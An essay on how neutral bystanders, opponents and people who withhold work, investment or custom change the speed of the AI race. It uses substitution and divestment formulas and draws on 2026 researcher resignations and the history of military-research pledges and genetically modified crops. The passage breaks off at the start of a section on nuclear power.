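# How neutral bystanders and critics affect the speed of a race to build a risky technology

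## The claim, the people it concerns, and when silence helps or hinders

In a technology race, several parties try to build the same technology, each wanting to be first or at least not last. Companies and governments are now racing to develop artificial intelligence (AI). Nuclear power, genetically modified crops and solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight into space) have also led to disputes over how fast to develop them, or whether to develop them at all.

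The claim is that people who do not build a technology, and people who oppose it for reasons a campaigner may think mistaken, can still change when it arrives. Almost no one builds the technology or campaigns about it, but accounts of these quarrels tend to focus on those who do. A farmer who fights a data centre (a warehouse of the computers on which AI runs) because its cooling fans hum may delay an AI company for months without having any view on machine intelligence. An engineer who chooses to design bridges instead reduces the number of people that company can hire.

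The claim compares AI's current pace with the pace it would have if more people worked on it. Engineers who already design bridges are part of the reason AI is not moving faster, but they do not slow it further by staying in their jobs. The pace changes when people change their jobs or plans, such as when a bridge designer joins an AI company or decides not to after planning to join.

### The people

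A builder, such as OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is a person, firm or state that works directly on the technology. An advocate tries to slow the race or speed it up. Katja Grace tentatively favoured caution in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), while Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate the whole economy, argues for haste.

An opponent speaks or acts against the technology, for whatever reason. In October 2025, for example, US senator Bernie Sanders released a video lecture titled "AI could wipe out the working class" (Technology and Society, *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?*). Someone who fears that AI will escape human control may think job losses matter less, but still find that Sanders's audience objects to the same companies. A sceptic doubts that the technology will become as powerful as builders and worried advocates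 expect. One example would be a researcher who studies bias in hiring software and regards talk of superhuman machines as salesmanship. A bystander takes no side and does nothing meant to help or hinder, like a dentist who has never thought about AI. The dentist may still affect the race, for instance through a pension fund that owns shares in chipmakers.

One person can belong to several of these groups. Dario Amodei is both a builder and an advocate of caution. He runs Anthropic, a leading AI company, and *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) credited him with the most detailed plans for slowing development. Other technology executives bristled at the idea that their companies could not ensure safety on their own.

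### What doing nothing does

Builders need outsiders to work for them, fund them and buy their products, and a person who does nothing withholds this support. Otherwise, builders only need outsiders not to get in the way. Many permits go through unless someone objects, and most new technologies are legal until a legislature bans them, so in these cases a person who does nothing lets the race proceed.

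Suppose an electrical engineer with no opinion about AI lives in a county where a company wants to build a data centre. A recruiter for the company writes to her, but she likes her present job and doesn't reply. The company has to look elsewhere, so her indifference has added a little friction, meaning any cost or delay that builders meet because other people withhold something or object. How much friction she adds depends on how easily the company can find a substitute. If an equally good engineer takes the post the following week, she has delayed the company by a week at most.

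Her savings are less straightforward. If she chooses her own investments and never gets round to buying shares in AI companies, she withholds money from them. But if her employer enrols her by default in a pension fund that tracks the whole stock market, the fund buys those shares for her every month, so she contributes a tiny amount unless she fills in a form to stop it.

Next the county announces a hearing on whether to rezone the farmland where the data centre would stand. The hearing is a veto point, a decision at which one refusal stops or delays a project. She and most of her neighbours stay at home, so the board hears only from the company, and it approves the rezoning. All the company needed from her was that she stay away. If she had gone and complained about traffic, her complaint might have counted for as much as a speech on the future of humanity, and possibly for more, because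 zoning boards consider traffic.

As a voter, she also mostly makes the race easier. While no law restrains the builders, they don't need her vote, and her lack of interest leaves legislators with one less reason to act. But when builders want something new from the legislature, such as a subsidy or a national law that overrides stricter local ones, they need active support, which she doesn't provide.

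So an engineer who does nothing slows the company a little, while a resident who does nothing helps it. Which effect is larger depends on how scarce electrical engineers are and how close the zoning board's vote was. To judge the effect of neutrality in any role, we need to know what happens by default when the person in it does nothing.

A lack of contributions can delay a technology even when nobody opposes it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but Grace points out that nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Around 1930, bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

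### Three meanings of "slower"

People who argue about slowing a technology often have different things in mind. Grace separates three of them.

The simplest kind of slowdown is less progress overall, as would happen if funding for AI in general fell. Another is a shift of effort away from the work that leads most directly to dangerous results. Widespread worry about very large AI models, for example, might send researchers and money to other projects, and the field as a whole could stay as busy as before. The third is a halt to some category of work until there is strong confidence that it is safe. Researchers might agree not to develop certain systems while those systems pose catastrophic risks. Such a halt may be a moratorium, a temporary stop imposed by law or agreed among the people doing the work, but it would be permanent if the systems turned out to be inherently unsafe.

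A bystander who keeps her savings out of technology shares can slow overall progress very slightly. She doesn't shift effort towards safer work unless the money goes there instead. She also can't bring about a halt that lasts until the technology is shown to be safe, because somebody has to decide what would count as showing it.

### Obstruction without understanding

Grace wrote her essay to challenge people worried about AI who would spend a decade and a half on the enormously ambitious project of making superhuman machines safe, but dismiss slowing their development as too ambitious. One of their reasons was that regulators do not understand advanced AI and would write the wrong rules.

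Grace answers that even wrong rules can slow things down. A car, a country or a conversation can malfunction in many more ways than it can function, so messing one up takes far less knowledge than making it run well. Her impression is that when governments regulate an activity badly, many things in the area usually go more slowly than people hoped. She makes the same argument about public dislike. People can dislike genetic engineering without knowing how it works, and their dislike has seriously held it back. From her own experience, she estimates that ethics and data-protection rules accounted for perhaps more than half the effort of running a harmless survey, though she says she may have misunderstood the rules.

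If this is right, the farmer with his cooling fans matters as much as an expert with the same power to delay the project. Grace was answering a post by Scott Alexander on the blog Astral Codex Ten, and Alexander conceded much of this. He named European rules on genetically modified crops and American restrictions on nuclear power as regulation that had effectively stopped an industry. But he doubted whether anyone worried about AI should want similar regulation of it, partly because he expected the most careful companies to suffer first.

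The three meanings of "slower" reveal a gap in the argument. Undiscerning obstruction can reduce overall progress, but it is a poor way to move effort to safer work, since a clumsy rule may restrict safety research as much as anything dangerous. It also gives builders no way to judge when a halt should end. Grace partly concedes this when she writes that speeding up one specific thing "might require understanding the thing in question", because advocates of caution who want safety research to outpace the rest of the field need to speed up one specific thing. Obstruction can also have little effect. A boycott of a product that earns an AI company very little costs the company very little, however many people join. Grace is suitably tentative in expecting that efforts to slow things near AI would slow AI on net, even if people aim them badly.

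Her list of what such efforts might look like is deliberately mundane, because she thought readers were picturing either terrorism or world government. Much of it consists of withholding contributions, or getting others to withhold them:

- declining to devote one's own career or millions of dollars to AI progress, and persuading researchers, funders and hardware makers to do likewise;
- organising researchers who already think their work might be catastrophic, so that they stop together;
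- moving money and people from dangerous research to other research;
- limiting the supply of computing power, through regulation, trade policy or the choices of sellers;
- publishing less, or changing how journals work so that a scientist can get credit for a result without releasing the details.

Other items involve objecting by telling the public that AI is becoming dangerous, stigmatising risky work, and drawing up precautions that companies must follow in defined situations.

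One of Grace's suggestions is to get people to stop "even if they don't agree with you", by negotiation, payment or public criticism. A chip supplier who thinks the fear of AI is nonsense may still turn down an order if dealing with the customer has become embarrassing. Grace says social norms can work the same way. Hardly anyone wears Victorian dress, including people who think it looks better than modern clothes, because it goes against the norm. Some norms survive with only a small core of believers, provided that others fear being scolded for breaking them or for failing to scold those who do. She argues that if a fair number of people came to think AI research was bad, many others might avoid it too. A bystander could then withhold help without becoming an opponent. Grace offers this as a possibility and does not measure it.

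### Whether the technology arrives anyway

All of this is wasted effort if the technology is coming regardless. Mechanize has put that view about as strongly as anyone. Its founders claimed, in an essay quoted at length in Drago's *Technocalvinism*, that physical constraints and economic incentives have already fixed the future course of civilisation, to a first approximation. As evidence, they cited separate civilisations that came up with the same inventions, and GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022 when enough computing power to do so had, by their estimate, existed only since around 2020.

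The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, gave a more careful version called the technological completion conjecture. It states that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The condition concerns science and technology as a whole, so the conjecture still applies if a single field shuts down. Bostrom expected that people would reach a neglected capability later by some indirect route, or that better instruments and general understanding would make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort would suffice.

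The conjecture is that for every such capability *c*, there is some time *t* at which humanity has *c*, with no limit on how late *t* may be. If public resistance delays a capability from 2030 to 2060, the conjecture is still true. Bostrom says that directing research funds one way or another may bring some capabilities sooner. He also says that the conjecture could be false, because a capability might be too hard to obtain however long people try, or people might never develop a technology that they could have developed. Obtaining a capability also does not mean that anyone will use it.

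The conjecture therefore doesn't refute the claim about bystanders and opponents, but Bostrom's reasoning suggests a limit on it. If general progress keeps making the neglected route easier, builders will need fewer willing engineers and less money, so a delay that depends on people withholding their labor and money should get harder to maintain.

Mechanize also makes a concession on timing. Its founders wrote that delaying or regulating a technology may be possible, though forgoing it is not. They compared humanity to a stream running into a valley, where barriers "will only delay the inevitable", in a passage that the essay *Water Above the Ocean* reproduces. The GPT-4 example supports them better, because it implies that any delay would be short. On their figures, GPT-4 appeared two years after the means to build it. But those means depended on earlier decisions. Drago replies that AI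 got this far this soon because of particular choices, among them Google's decision to publish the research behind today's language models and the billion-dollar pledge that launched OpenAI as a non-profit. His estimate that such choices brought general AI decades closer is a guess, but it is hard to dispute that they brought it closer. He also notes that Mechanize was recruiting, which he thinks odd for people who believe the outcome is settled. This point is weaker, because a firm can be sure that something will happen and still want to be the one that does it.

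Grace thinks even a one-year delay could be worthwhile, since safety research would continue, relations between governments might improve, and public opinion can change quickly, as it did over covid in February 2020. *Water Above the Ocean*, written by a self-described technodeterminist, reaches a similar view through a comparison with the British Empire. The empire was bound to end, but Canada, India and the United States left it in very different ways, and those differences still matter. Evidence may not be able to resolve part of the disagreement, because Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that prominent debates about the future of AI are fundamentally philosophical disagreements about how technology changes. But people can investigate narrower questions, such as how many months a zoning fight delays a builder.

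### The same question from the other side

Advocates of speed have as much reason to ask when silence helps or hinders. They want engineers to answer recruiters and residents to stay at home. Delay can also do harm. *Water Above the Ocean* predicts that union resistance to self-driving cars will lead to deaths that the cars would have prevented, and Grace acknowledges that people who hope AI will cure ageing may not live to see it if it arrives late. Advocates also fear losing the race. In September 2026, President Trump likened critics of AI to "very negative forces" who raise scenarios that will not happen, according to a Reuters report relayed in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026). Asked whether the industry should slow down or face tighter rules, he answered that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep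 it that way.

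## Estimating what happens when people withhold their work, money or custom

When an engineer turns down a job at an AI company, the company loses somewhere between none and all of one engineer's work. Grace thinks that people who discuss slowing AI tend to overlook partial effects, and treat a measure as worthless if it won't delay AI forever or stop every dangerous project. In her view, such things "often come down to actual finite quantities".

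An estimate of the quantity takes four steps.

1. Name the input as narrowly as builders need it. "Engineers" is too broad if the people in short supply are those who can manage a very large training run.
2. Ask what share of the people who would otherwise have supplied it now refuse. Someone who was never going to apply has withheld nothing.
3. Ask how easily builders replace them.
4. Convert the shortfall into time. A lasting cut in the workforce makes every later year a little slower. A one-off loss of money or equipment sets a growing builder back to where it stood some days or weeks earlier.

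Most of the disagreement is about the third step.

### How much of a refusal survives substitution

80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers that do good, once stressed replaceability. A surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations hasn't saved 100 lives if another surgeon would have performed most of them, and a person who takes a harmful job does little harm if someone else would have taken it. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), the organisation apologised for having put this too simply. Replaceability makes a worker's true effect smaller than it looks, but we can't tell from the argument alone how much smaller, and the remaining harm can still be large. Some skilled posts stay empty when the best candidate turns them down.

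Textbook economics gives a way to fill in the number. Suppose that when pay rises by 1%, the number of people willing to work for builders rises by *s* per cent, and the number builders want to employ falls by *d* per cent. Economists call *s* the elasticity of labour supply and *d* the elasticity of labour demand. Now a share *a* of the willing workers refuse. Builders are short of staff at the old rate of pay, so they raise it by some percentage *x*. Higher pay draws in *s* × *x* per cent more workers, which makes up part of the loss, and it also leads builders to cut their hiring plans by *d* × *x* per cent. Pay settles where the two sides match:

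−*a* + *s* × *x* = −*d* × *x*, so *x* = *a* / (*s* + *d*)

Employment has fallen by *d* × *x*, which gives the substitution formula:

fall in employment ≈ *a* × *d* / (*s* + *d*)

The fraction *d*/(*s* + *d*) is the share of each refusal that remains after substitution. It lies between zero and one, and equals one half when the two elasticities are equal. Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown* uses the same fraction to argue against the claim that taking a job in an unethical industry changes nothing. In a comment on Kuhn's post, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours put the usual range at 0.2 to 0.8 of a job for each extra worker.

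80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* argues that this reasoning applies even to one person, because employers adjust in jumps. Most single refusals, such as an engineer not replying to a recruiter, don't change a company's pay or plans, but occasionally one does. If 1,000 refusals would move the market, one refusal has on average a thousandth of that effect.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a tenth of potential AI researchers refuse to work for builders, and that *s* = 2 and *d* = 0.5. Pay rises by 10/2.5, or 4%, which brings in 8% more workers from elsewhere, and the workforce ends up about 2% smaller. If progress rises with the square root of the number of researchers, because people duplicate one another's work and wait for the same computers, research goes about 1% slower and a ten-year project takes about five weeks longer. If progress rose in direct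 proportion to the workforce, the delay would be about ten weeks.

The answer depends heavily on *s*. For widely useful skills *s* is high, because people can move into AI from finance or web development. Very few people have already trained a frontier model, and a 4% rise won't produce more of them this year, so *s* is low for that experience. The table uses the same 10% refusal and square root, and its elasticities are again illustrative.

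| Who refuses | *s* | *d* | Part of each refusal that survives | Fall in workforce | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with transferable skills | 2 | 0.5 | 20% | 2% | 1% |
| People with partly transferable skills | 1 | 1 | 50% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Rare specialists | 0.2 | 0.5 | 71% | 7% | 3.6% |
| Specialists nobody can replace | 0 | 0.5 | 100% | 10% | 5% |

Even the last column may be too low for the specialists, because the square root assumes that colleagues can cover for whoever is missing. If everyone else has to wait for the missing specialists, the slowdown is closer to the full 7% or 10%. The slowdown shrinks over time, though, as students notice the high pay and train for these jobs.

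The piece on economics gives a similar ranking. It puts the surviving part below a half in banking and consultancy, where workers can easily go elsewhere, and near one for very specialised jobs, such as those at GiveWell, a charity evaluator that has said it struggles to find people who meet its criteria. In professions where a licensing body fixes the number of places, it is about zero, because the next applicant on the list takes the place.

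AI companies look more like GiveWell than like a licensed profession, but it is hard to say how much more. Kuhn argues that some rich firms hire everyone good enough who applies, so a refusal leaves them one person short. A commenter on Kuhn's post doubted this, because a firm has to set its standard somewhere and will probably lower it over time if good applicants become scarce. It would then hire people it would once have rejected, so someone who refused a job would look irreplaceable that month but less so a year later.

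Builders can also replace people with machines. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Claude, Anthropic's own AI, was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code by June. A company that can hand work to software will cut hiring more readily when pay rises, so *d* is higher and the formula gives a larger fall in employment. But the software does the work instead, so progress slows less than employment falls. For such a company, a 2% smaller workforce probably means a delay of much less than 1%, unless the missing people are the ones who decide what the software should try.

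### Refusing to do military research

In 1985 physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois began circulating a pledge not to seek or accept money from the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's programme to build a shield against nuclear missiles. By the following spring about 6,500 academic scientists and graduate students had signed, including more than half of the professors in the country's top twenty physics departments.

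That overstates *a*, which it would put above 50%, because defence contractors and government laboratories, not physics professors, did most of the programme's work. The programme's managers also said that more university researchers wanted grants than they could pay for. Congress went on spending billions of dollars a year. Nobody built the shield, but the technical difficulty and the end of the Cold War explain that better than the pledge does. The organisers also hoped to persuade Congress that physicists thought the idea unworkable, and for that purpose it didn't matter whether a signer would ever have applied for the money.

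Google's staff came closer to stopping a project. In 2017 the US Defense Department started Project Maven, which used machine learning to pick out objects in drone footage, and Google supplied some of the technology. In the spring of 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a letter of protest, and about a dozen resigned. In June the company said it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. The protest led one of the world's best AI companies to withhold its work, a far larger effect than the formula would give for the loss of a dozen engineers.

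Other companies then took over Google's work on the project, chiefly Palantir, a data-analysis firm that sells to armies and intelligence agencies. In 2024 the Pentagon awarded Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million for the system that grew out of Maven. The handover may have delayed the project by some months, but a longer delay seems unlikely.

Something similar happened with whole companies in 2026. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated it a "supply chain risk". According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* (2026), OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had turned down. Nearly a thousand of their employees signed a letter under the slogan "We Will Not Be Divided", urging both companies to resist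 the pressure. One company's refusal achieves little if another takes the work, but only a handful of suppliers can do it, so a refusal by all of them would leave the customer without a comparable supplier.

### AI researchers in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described it as a request for the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. A few days later, Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signers. One was Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

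None of the signatories undertook to stop work, and signing did little to harm their standing with their employer. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by Zvi, reproduces a statement in which OpenAI itself hoped to contribute to such tools. A month later, on 28 August, the company began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. The letter therefore adds nothing to an estimate of labour withheld. It may greatly affect what governments do, but that is a different route and needs a separate estimate.

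Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September, after three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In a note reprinted in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026), he wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first". He asked researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway". According to *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026), Coxon left two months before his shares in the company would have vested, and gave them up. Few people will give up that much money to abstain, which is one reason to expect *a* to stay small.

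When Coxon, a researcher, first moved from one builder to another, the field as a whole lost nothing. He later left the industry, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). The field then lost only one skilled person's labour, less whatever his replacement does.

The attention was much larger. Antonin puts the resignation note at more than 115 million views, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, describe a surge of public concern about AI risk, which grew further when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. The next resignation may not have the same effect. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, notes that earlier researchers had quit with similar warnings and few people outside the field had noticed. He attributes the difference to a year of alarming incidents and scientific breakthroughs, which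 had made the public ready to react by the time Coxon happened to resign.

Other people left too. Joe Benton quit Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026) reported that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October and had called the company's culture "broken". But Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and left at about the same time as Benton, says in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) that few people leave the company. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes two senior Anthropic researchers who publicly agreed with much of what Coxon said but stayed in their jobs. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance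 that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to make modern AI possible, wanted more researchers to leave frontier AI companies. On 8 October, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) asked them to reflect on whether they wanted to be part of a dangerous race. He granted that there are real reasons to stay, since insiders have far more information and resources than the public. But he thought the companies' safety efforts were not slowing the race enough, partly because they can conflict with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. His proposal was as much to move labour as to withhold it, since researchers could go to LawZero, a non-profit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. LawZero had just received commitments of more than $200 million from Canada and Germany, and he said that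 it lacked time and people.

The usual objection to withholding work is that somebody worse will take the job. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, reports that many safety researchers feel trapped: if they stop, "less conscientious people take their place", and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm.

The reply contains two claims that are in tension. If a builder replaces everyone who leaves, their leaving doesn't slow it down, and each replacement may care less. The work does slow if the builder can't replace them, but then no less conscientious person takes the job. At the 20% used in the worked example, a builder that loses five researchers ends up with four replacements and one vacancy. Whether that is a good result for an advocate of caution depends on what the five were achieving by staying, compared with their four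 replacements.

The people who left tend to think that staying achieved little. Zarkesh was disturbed by how hard it seemed to be to justify any decision that might let Anthropic fall behind, because employees who believe their company is the most responsible one see a moral case for keeping it ahead. But these are the impressions of people who chose to leave, and those who stayed presumably see more value in staying. By contrast, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who thinks a lot about AI risk, announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that he was joining the company to help design Claude's character.

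How much a resignation slows the race also depends on the person's job. Coxon worked on training, which makes models more capable. When a researcher who works only on catching dangerous behaviour quits, the company moves about as fast as before, but with less checking. Bengio's appeal would therefore do more to slow the race if he aimed it at the people who make models more capable.

### Money

Selling shares in a company takes no money out of it, because the shares pass from one owner to another (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2023, slides). But the seller has to offer the buyer a slightly lower price, and a lower share price raises the company's cost of capital, which is the return it must offer investors to raise money. Some projects that were barely worth doing are then no longer worthwhile, and the company grows more slowly.

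How big is the effect? Berk and van Binsbergen (2021), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, found that three numbers are enough for a close approximation: the share of all invested wealth that belongs to people who refuse to hold the targeted companies (*k*), the share of the market that those companies make up (*f*), and the correlation between their returns and everyone else's (*r*). Under the usual textbook assumptions, with targeted shares about as volatile as the market, the rise works out as:

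rise in cost of capital ≈ *m* × *f* × (1 − *r*²) × *k* / (1 − *k*)

Here *m* is the extra yearly return that investors demand for holding shares instead of something safe. The last fraction accounts for the remaining investors having to hold the shares that the others won't. The term in *r* measures how poorly other shares substitute for the targeted ones. If the two groups of shares rise and fall together, investors hardly care which they own, and a tiny discount is enough to make them switch.

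According to a summary of the paper on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2025), socially conscious investing makes up under 2% of US stock market wealth, and the targeted firms are about a quarter of all firms. With *m* at 6% and *r* at 0.93, both chosen here for illustration, the formula gives a rise in the cost of capital of about 0.4 basis points (0.004 percentage points), compared with the paper's own baseline of 0.44 basis points. To raise the cost of capital by one percentage point, the people refusing to invest would need to own roughly 83% of all wealth.

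The effect stays small even if 2% is too low. One of the paper's authors said in an interview with the Stanford Graduate School of Business that a trade group's much higher count of ethical investors produces an effect of only 8 basis points, too little to change what companies build. AI shares may move less closely with the rest of the market than the firms in the paper did, but lowering *r* to 0.7 raises the baseline to only about 1.6 basis points.

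Data on actual returns pose a more serious challenge. Advisor Perspectives' *The Dubious Financial Impact of Impact Investing* (2022) cites a 2019 study in which companies that scored one standard deviation worse on environmental, social and governance behaviour had expected returns 13 basis points a month higher, or about 1.6 percentage points a year. That is hundreds of times the model's figure. If investors' distaste caused all of it, shunning a company would be quite expensive for the company. But investors may also demand higher returns from badly run or polluting firms because they expect lawsuits and new regulations, even if nobody sells a share on principle. The study supports the idea that disliked companies pay more for capital, but it doesn't show how much of the extra cost a divestment campaign could cause.

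Berk and van Binsbergen prefer that socially conscious investors keep their shares and vote them. An investor who sells also gives the vote to a buyer who probably cares less about social goals. AI researchers raise the same objection to resigning.

The biggest AI builders have lately been raising so much new money that these amounts are negligible in comparison. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced how Anthropic paid for a $50 billion expansion that it announced when its revenue was running at under $9 billion a year. Investors led by the asset manager Apollo committed $34.5 billion of debt to buy Google's AI chips, which Anthropic leases. Others lent about $15.2 billion to build five data centres. Broadcom, which profits as use of the chips grows, promised to cover most of the lenders' losses on the chips if Anthropic stopped paying, and Google made a similar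 promise for the data centres.

Lenders put up $4.5 billion of this without Broadcom's protection and charged 8.5% instead of 5.75%. Anthropic's backers accepted the extra 2.75 percentage points and went ahead. That increase is more than 600 times the 0.44 basis points from the divestment model. An extra 0.44 basis points on the whole $50 billion would add about $2.2 million a year. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leading companies' computing power.

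The Information, a technology news site, described capital as the main bottleneck in the AI build-out when it introduced a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. These companies rent out computing power and are smaller than Google or Microsoft, so they may well find it harder to raise money. Larger companies also have to care what outside investors think if they spend more than they earn. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page reports that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter of 2026.

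If investors did become scarce, guarantors' decisions would matter most. Thousands of pension savers can sell their holdings with no noticeable effect, but if Broadcom had declined to guarantee the chip deal, $30 billion of the debt would have cost more or not been raised at all. In the formula, *s* is very high for savers and low for Broadcom.

According to the same Epoch AI page, the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, a builder with 10% less capacity would be about a month behind where it would otherwise have been. Withholding land or electricity could delay it longer, because a site with a large power connection takes time to prepare and needs permits that a county can refuse.

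### Custom

A boycott reduces an AI company's sales only if the customers who leave outweigh those who join. The best-measured case came at the end of February 2026, when OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon after Anthropic's refusal, and users began urging one another to delete ChatGPT. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that US uninstalls of the app rose by 295% in a single day.

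That means about four times as many people as usual deleted the app that day, but the usual number is very small. Many of them went straight to a competitor in the same race, and Anthropic's Claude climbed to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps. The boycott punished OpenAI for its decision and perhaps made other companies more wary of a similar one, but there is no sign that it slowed AI development.

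OpenAI's revenue had passed an annual rate of $25 billion that same month, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's annual rate rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May. At that rate of growth, a boycott that permanently removed a tenth of Anthropic's revenue would have delayed its revenue growth by about ten days. Someone who has never used a chatbot doesn't reduce these figures, since the companies were not counting on their money.

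A boycott could do more harm by discouraging lenders. They agreed to pay for Anthropic's chips because they expected its revenue to keep rising for years, though they had little history to go on. If enough customers left to slow that growth, the next $35 billion might be much harder to borrow, even if the lost sales were small. Large buyers could do this more easily than individuals, much as European supermarkets did when they dropped genetically modified food. A bank or government that cancels its contract removes thousands of users at once, and lenders will hear about it.

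### Signs that an estimate has gone wrong

The most common mistake is to count signatures as departures. At Google in 2018 there were more than 300 signatures for every resignation, and putting all 4,000 signatures into the substitution formula would have predicted a staffing crisis that never happened. A related mistake is to count a departure from one company as a departure from the race. Whether someone should be added to *a* depends on where they went next.

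Changes in pay can help show whether a refusal is large enough to matter. If it is, and builders are trying to replace the missing people, they should be offering more for the same skills or taking longer to fill posts. In the worked example, pay rises by 4%. If a campaign reports that a tenth of researchers have refused but neither pay nor vacancies have changed, most of that tenth were probably never going to apply. This check works badly in a boom, when pay is rising anyway, so it helps to compare the boycotted specialism with a similar one that nobody is boycotting.

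Percentages given without a starting level, such as the 295%, deserve suspicion, as do figures for shares sold that leave out who bought them. An estimate of exactly zero usually means that someone has assumed perfect substitutes without looking for any. A builder's supporters who defend a zero should be able to point to the people who would fill the posts at the same pay and to the same standard.

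## Checking the claim against technologies that met resistance

American utilities ordered 41 nuclear reactors in 1973, two in 1978 and none in 1979, according to Time's *It’s dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten*. Orders had already almost stopped by March 1979, when a reactor partly melted down at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The accident and the protests that followed therefore didn't cause most of the decline, although people often blame them for it.

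This mistake is easy to make when a technology was unpopular and also did badly. Five questions help to avoid it:

- What slowed: research, use, or both? Laboratories can carry on for decades after a country stops using a product.
- Where did it slow? Work that stops in one country may continue in another.
- How long was the delay, compared with what would have happened anyway?
- Who refused? It may have been a shop or a launch site, and not the people with placards.
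- What else was going on at the time?

### Modified crops and the supermarkets

Scientists made the first genetically modified plants in the early 1980s. European activists, including the German Greens, soon questioned their safety, but few people were interested. Most Europeans in the mid-1980s had not heard of the technology, and Europe had essentially no rules on it until 1990.

In March 1996, after years of assurances that beef was safe, the British government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with mad cow disease. The first shipments of genetically modified crops from America reached Europe the same year. In February 1997 newspapers reported that Scottish scientists had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Neither the disease nor the sheep had anything to do with the crops, but newspapers began to write far more about the crops and in a more hostile tone.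 Between 1996 and 1999 opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain.

Campaigners blocked ships, tore up trial fields and, dressed as superheroes, took over Monsanto's offices. Their protests were small, apparently with no marches of tens of thousands, but they got a lot of media coverage. In 1997 several governments, including Austria's, banned genetically modified crops that the European Union had approved.

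Supermarkets did not at first object to genetically modified food. From 1996 Sainsbury's and Safeway sold British shoppers a purée made from modified tomatoes. They labelled it clearly and charged less for it by weight than for ordinary purée, and it sold well. In March 1998 Iceland, a frozen-food chain, promised to remove modified ingredients from its own products. Friends of the Earth handed out leaflets to the customers of the other chains. By the spring of 1999 most large European supermarkets and several big food manufacturers had followed Iceland, and the tomato purée went off sale.

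A supermarket lost little by giving way. It could buy ordinary soya instead, and its customers would not notice the difference, because the main benefit of modified soya was easier weed control for farmers. If it kept modified ingredients, uneasy customers could shop elsewhere, and each rival chain that switched made this more likely.

The switch also changed the effect of shoppers who didn't care. In 1997, a shopper who never read labels bought modified soya without knowing it, which gave the seed companies a little money. In 2000, the same shopper, still not reading labels, bought hardly any. A boycott removes only the customers who join it, but the supermarkets responded to the unease of some shoppers by ending these purchases for all of them.

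However, European farmers kept feeding imported genetically modified soya to their animals, and shops did not have to label the meat. The supermarkets also acted after the first national bans, so they strengthened a trend that had already begun.

In June 1999 five governments refused to accept any new approvals of genetically modified crops until the EU tightened its rules. Their refusal was enough to create a moratorium without a law, and the EU did not authorise another modified crop until 2004. Seed companies, by then facing different rules in different countries, came to prefer a single strict European standard. In 2018 European farmers grew about 100,000 hectares of modified crops, while American farmers grew more than 70 million.

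The resistance nearly stopped the planting of genetically modified crops in Europe and slowed European research. Field trials fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, and guarding a single British wheat trial cost an extra £180,000. The resistance had much less effect on the technology elsewhere, and in 2012 the German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina.

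*Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023) estimates that protest raised the probability of the EU's moratorium on approving genetically modified crops by 30 to 50 percentage points. The moratorium lasted about five years, so by that estimate protest delayed new approvals by an expected 1.5 to 2.5 years. The effect on planting has lasted much longer. EU negotiators did not agree to free many gene-edited plants from most of the rules until December 2025.

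### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is harder to read, because opposition grew while demand was weakening, costs were rising and regulators were adding rules.

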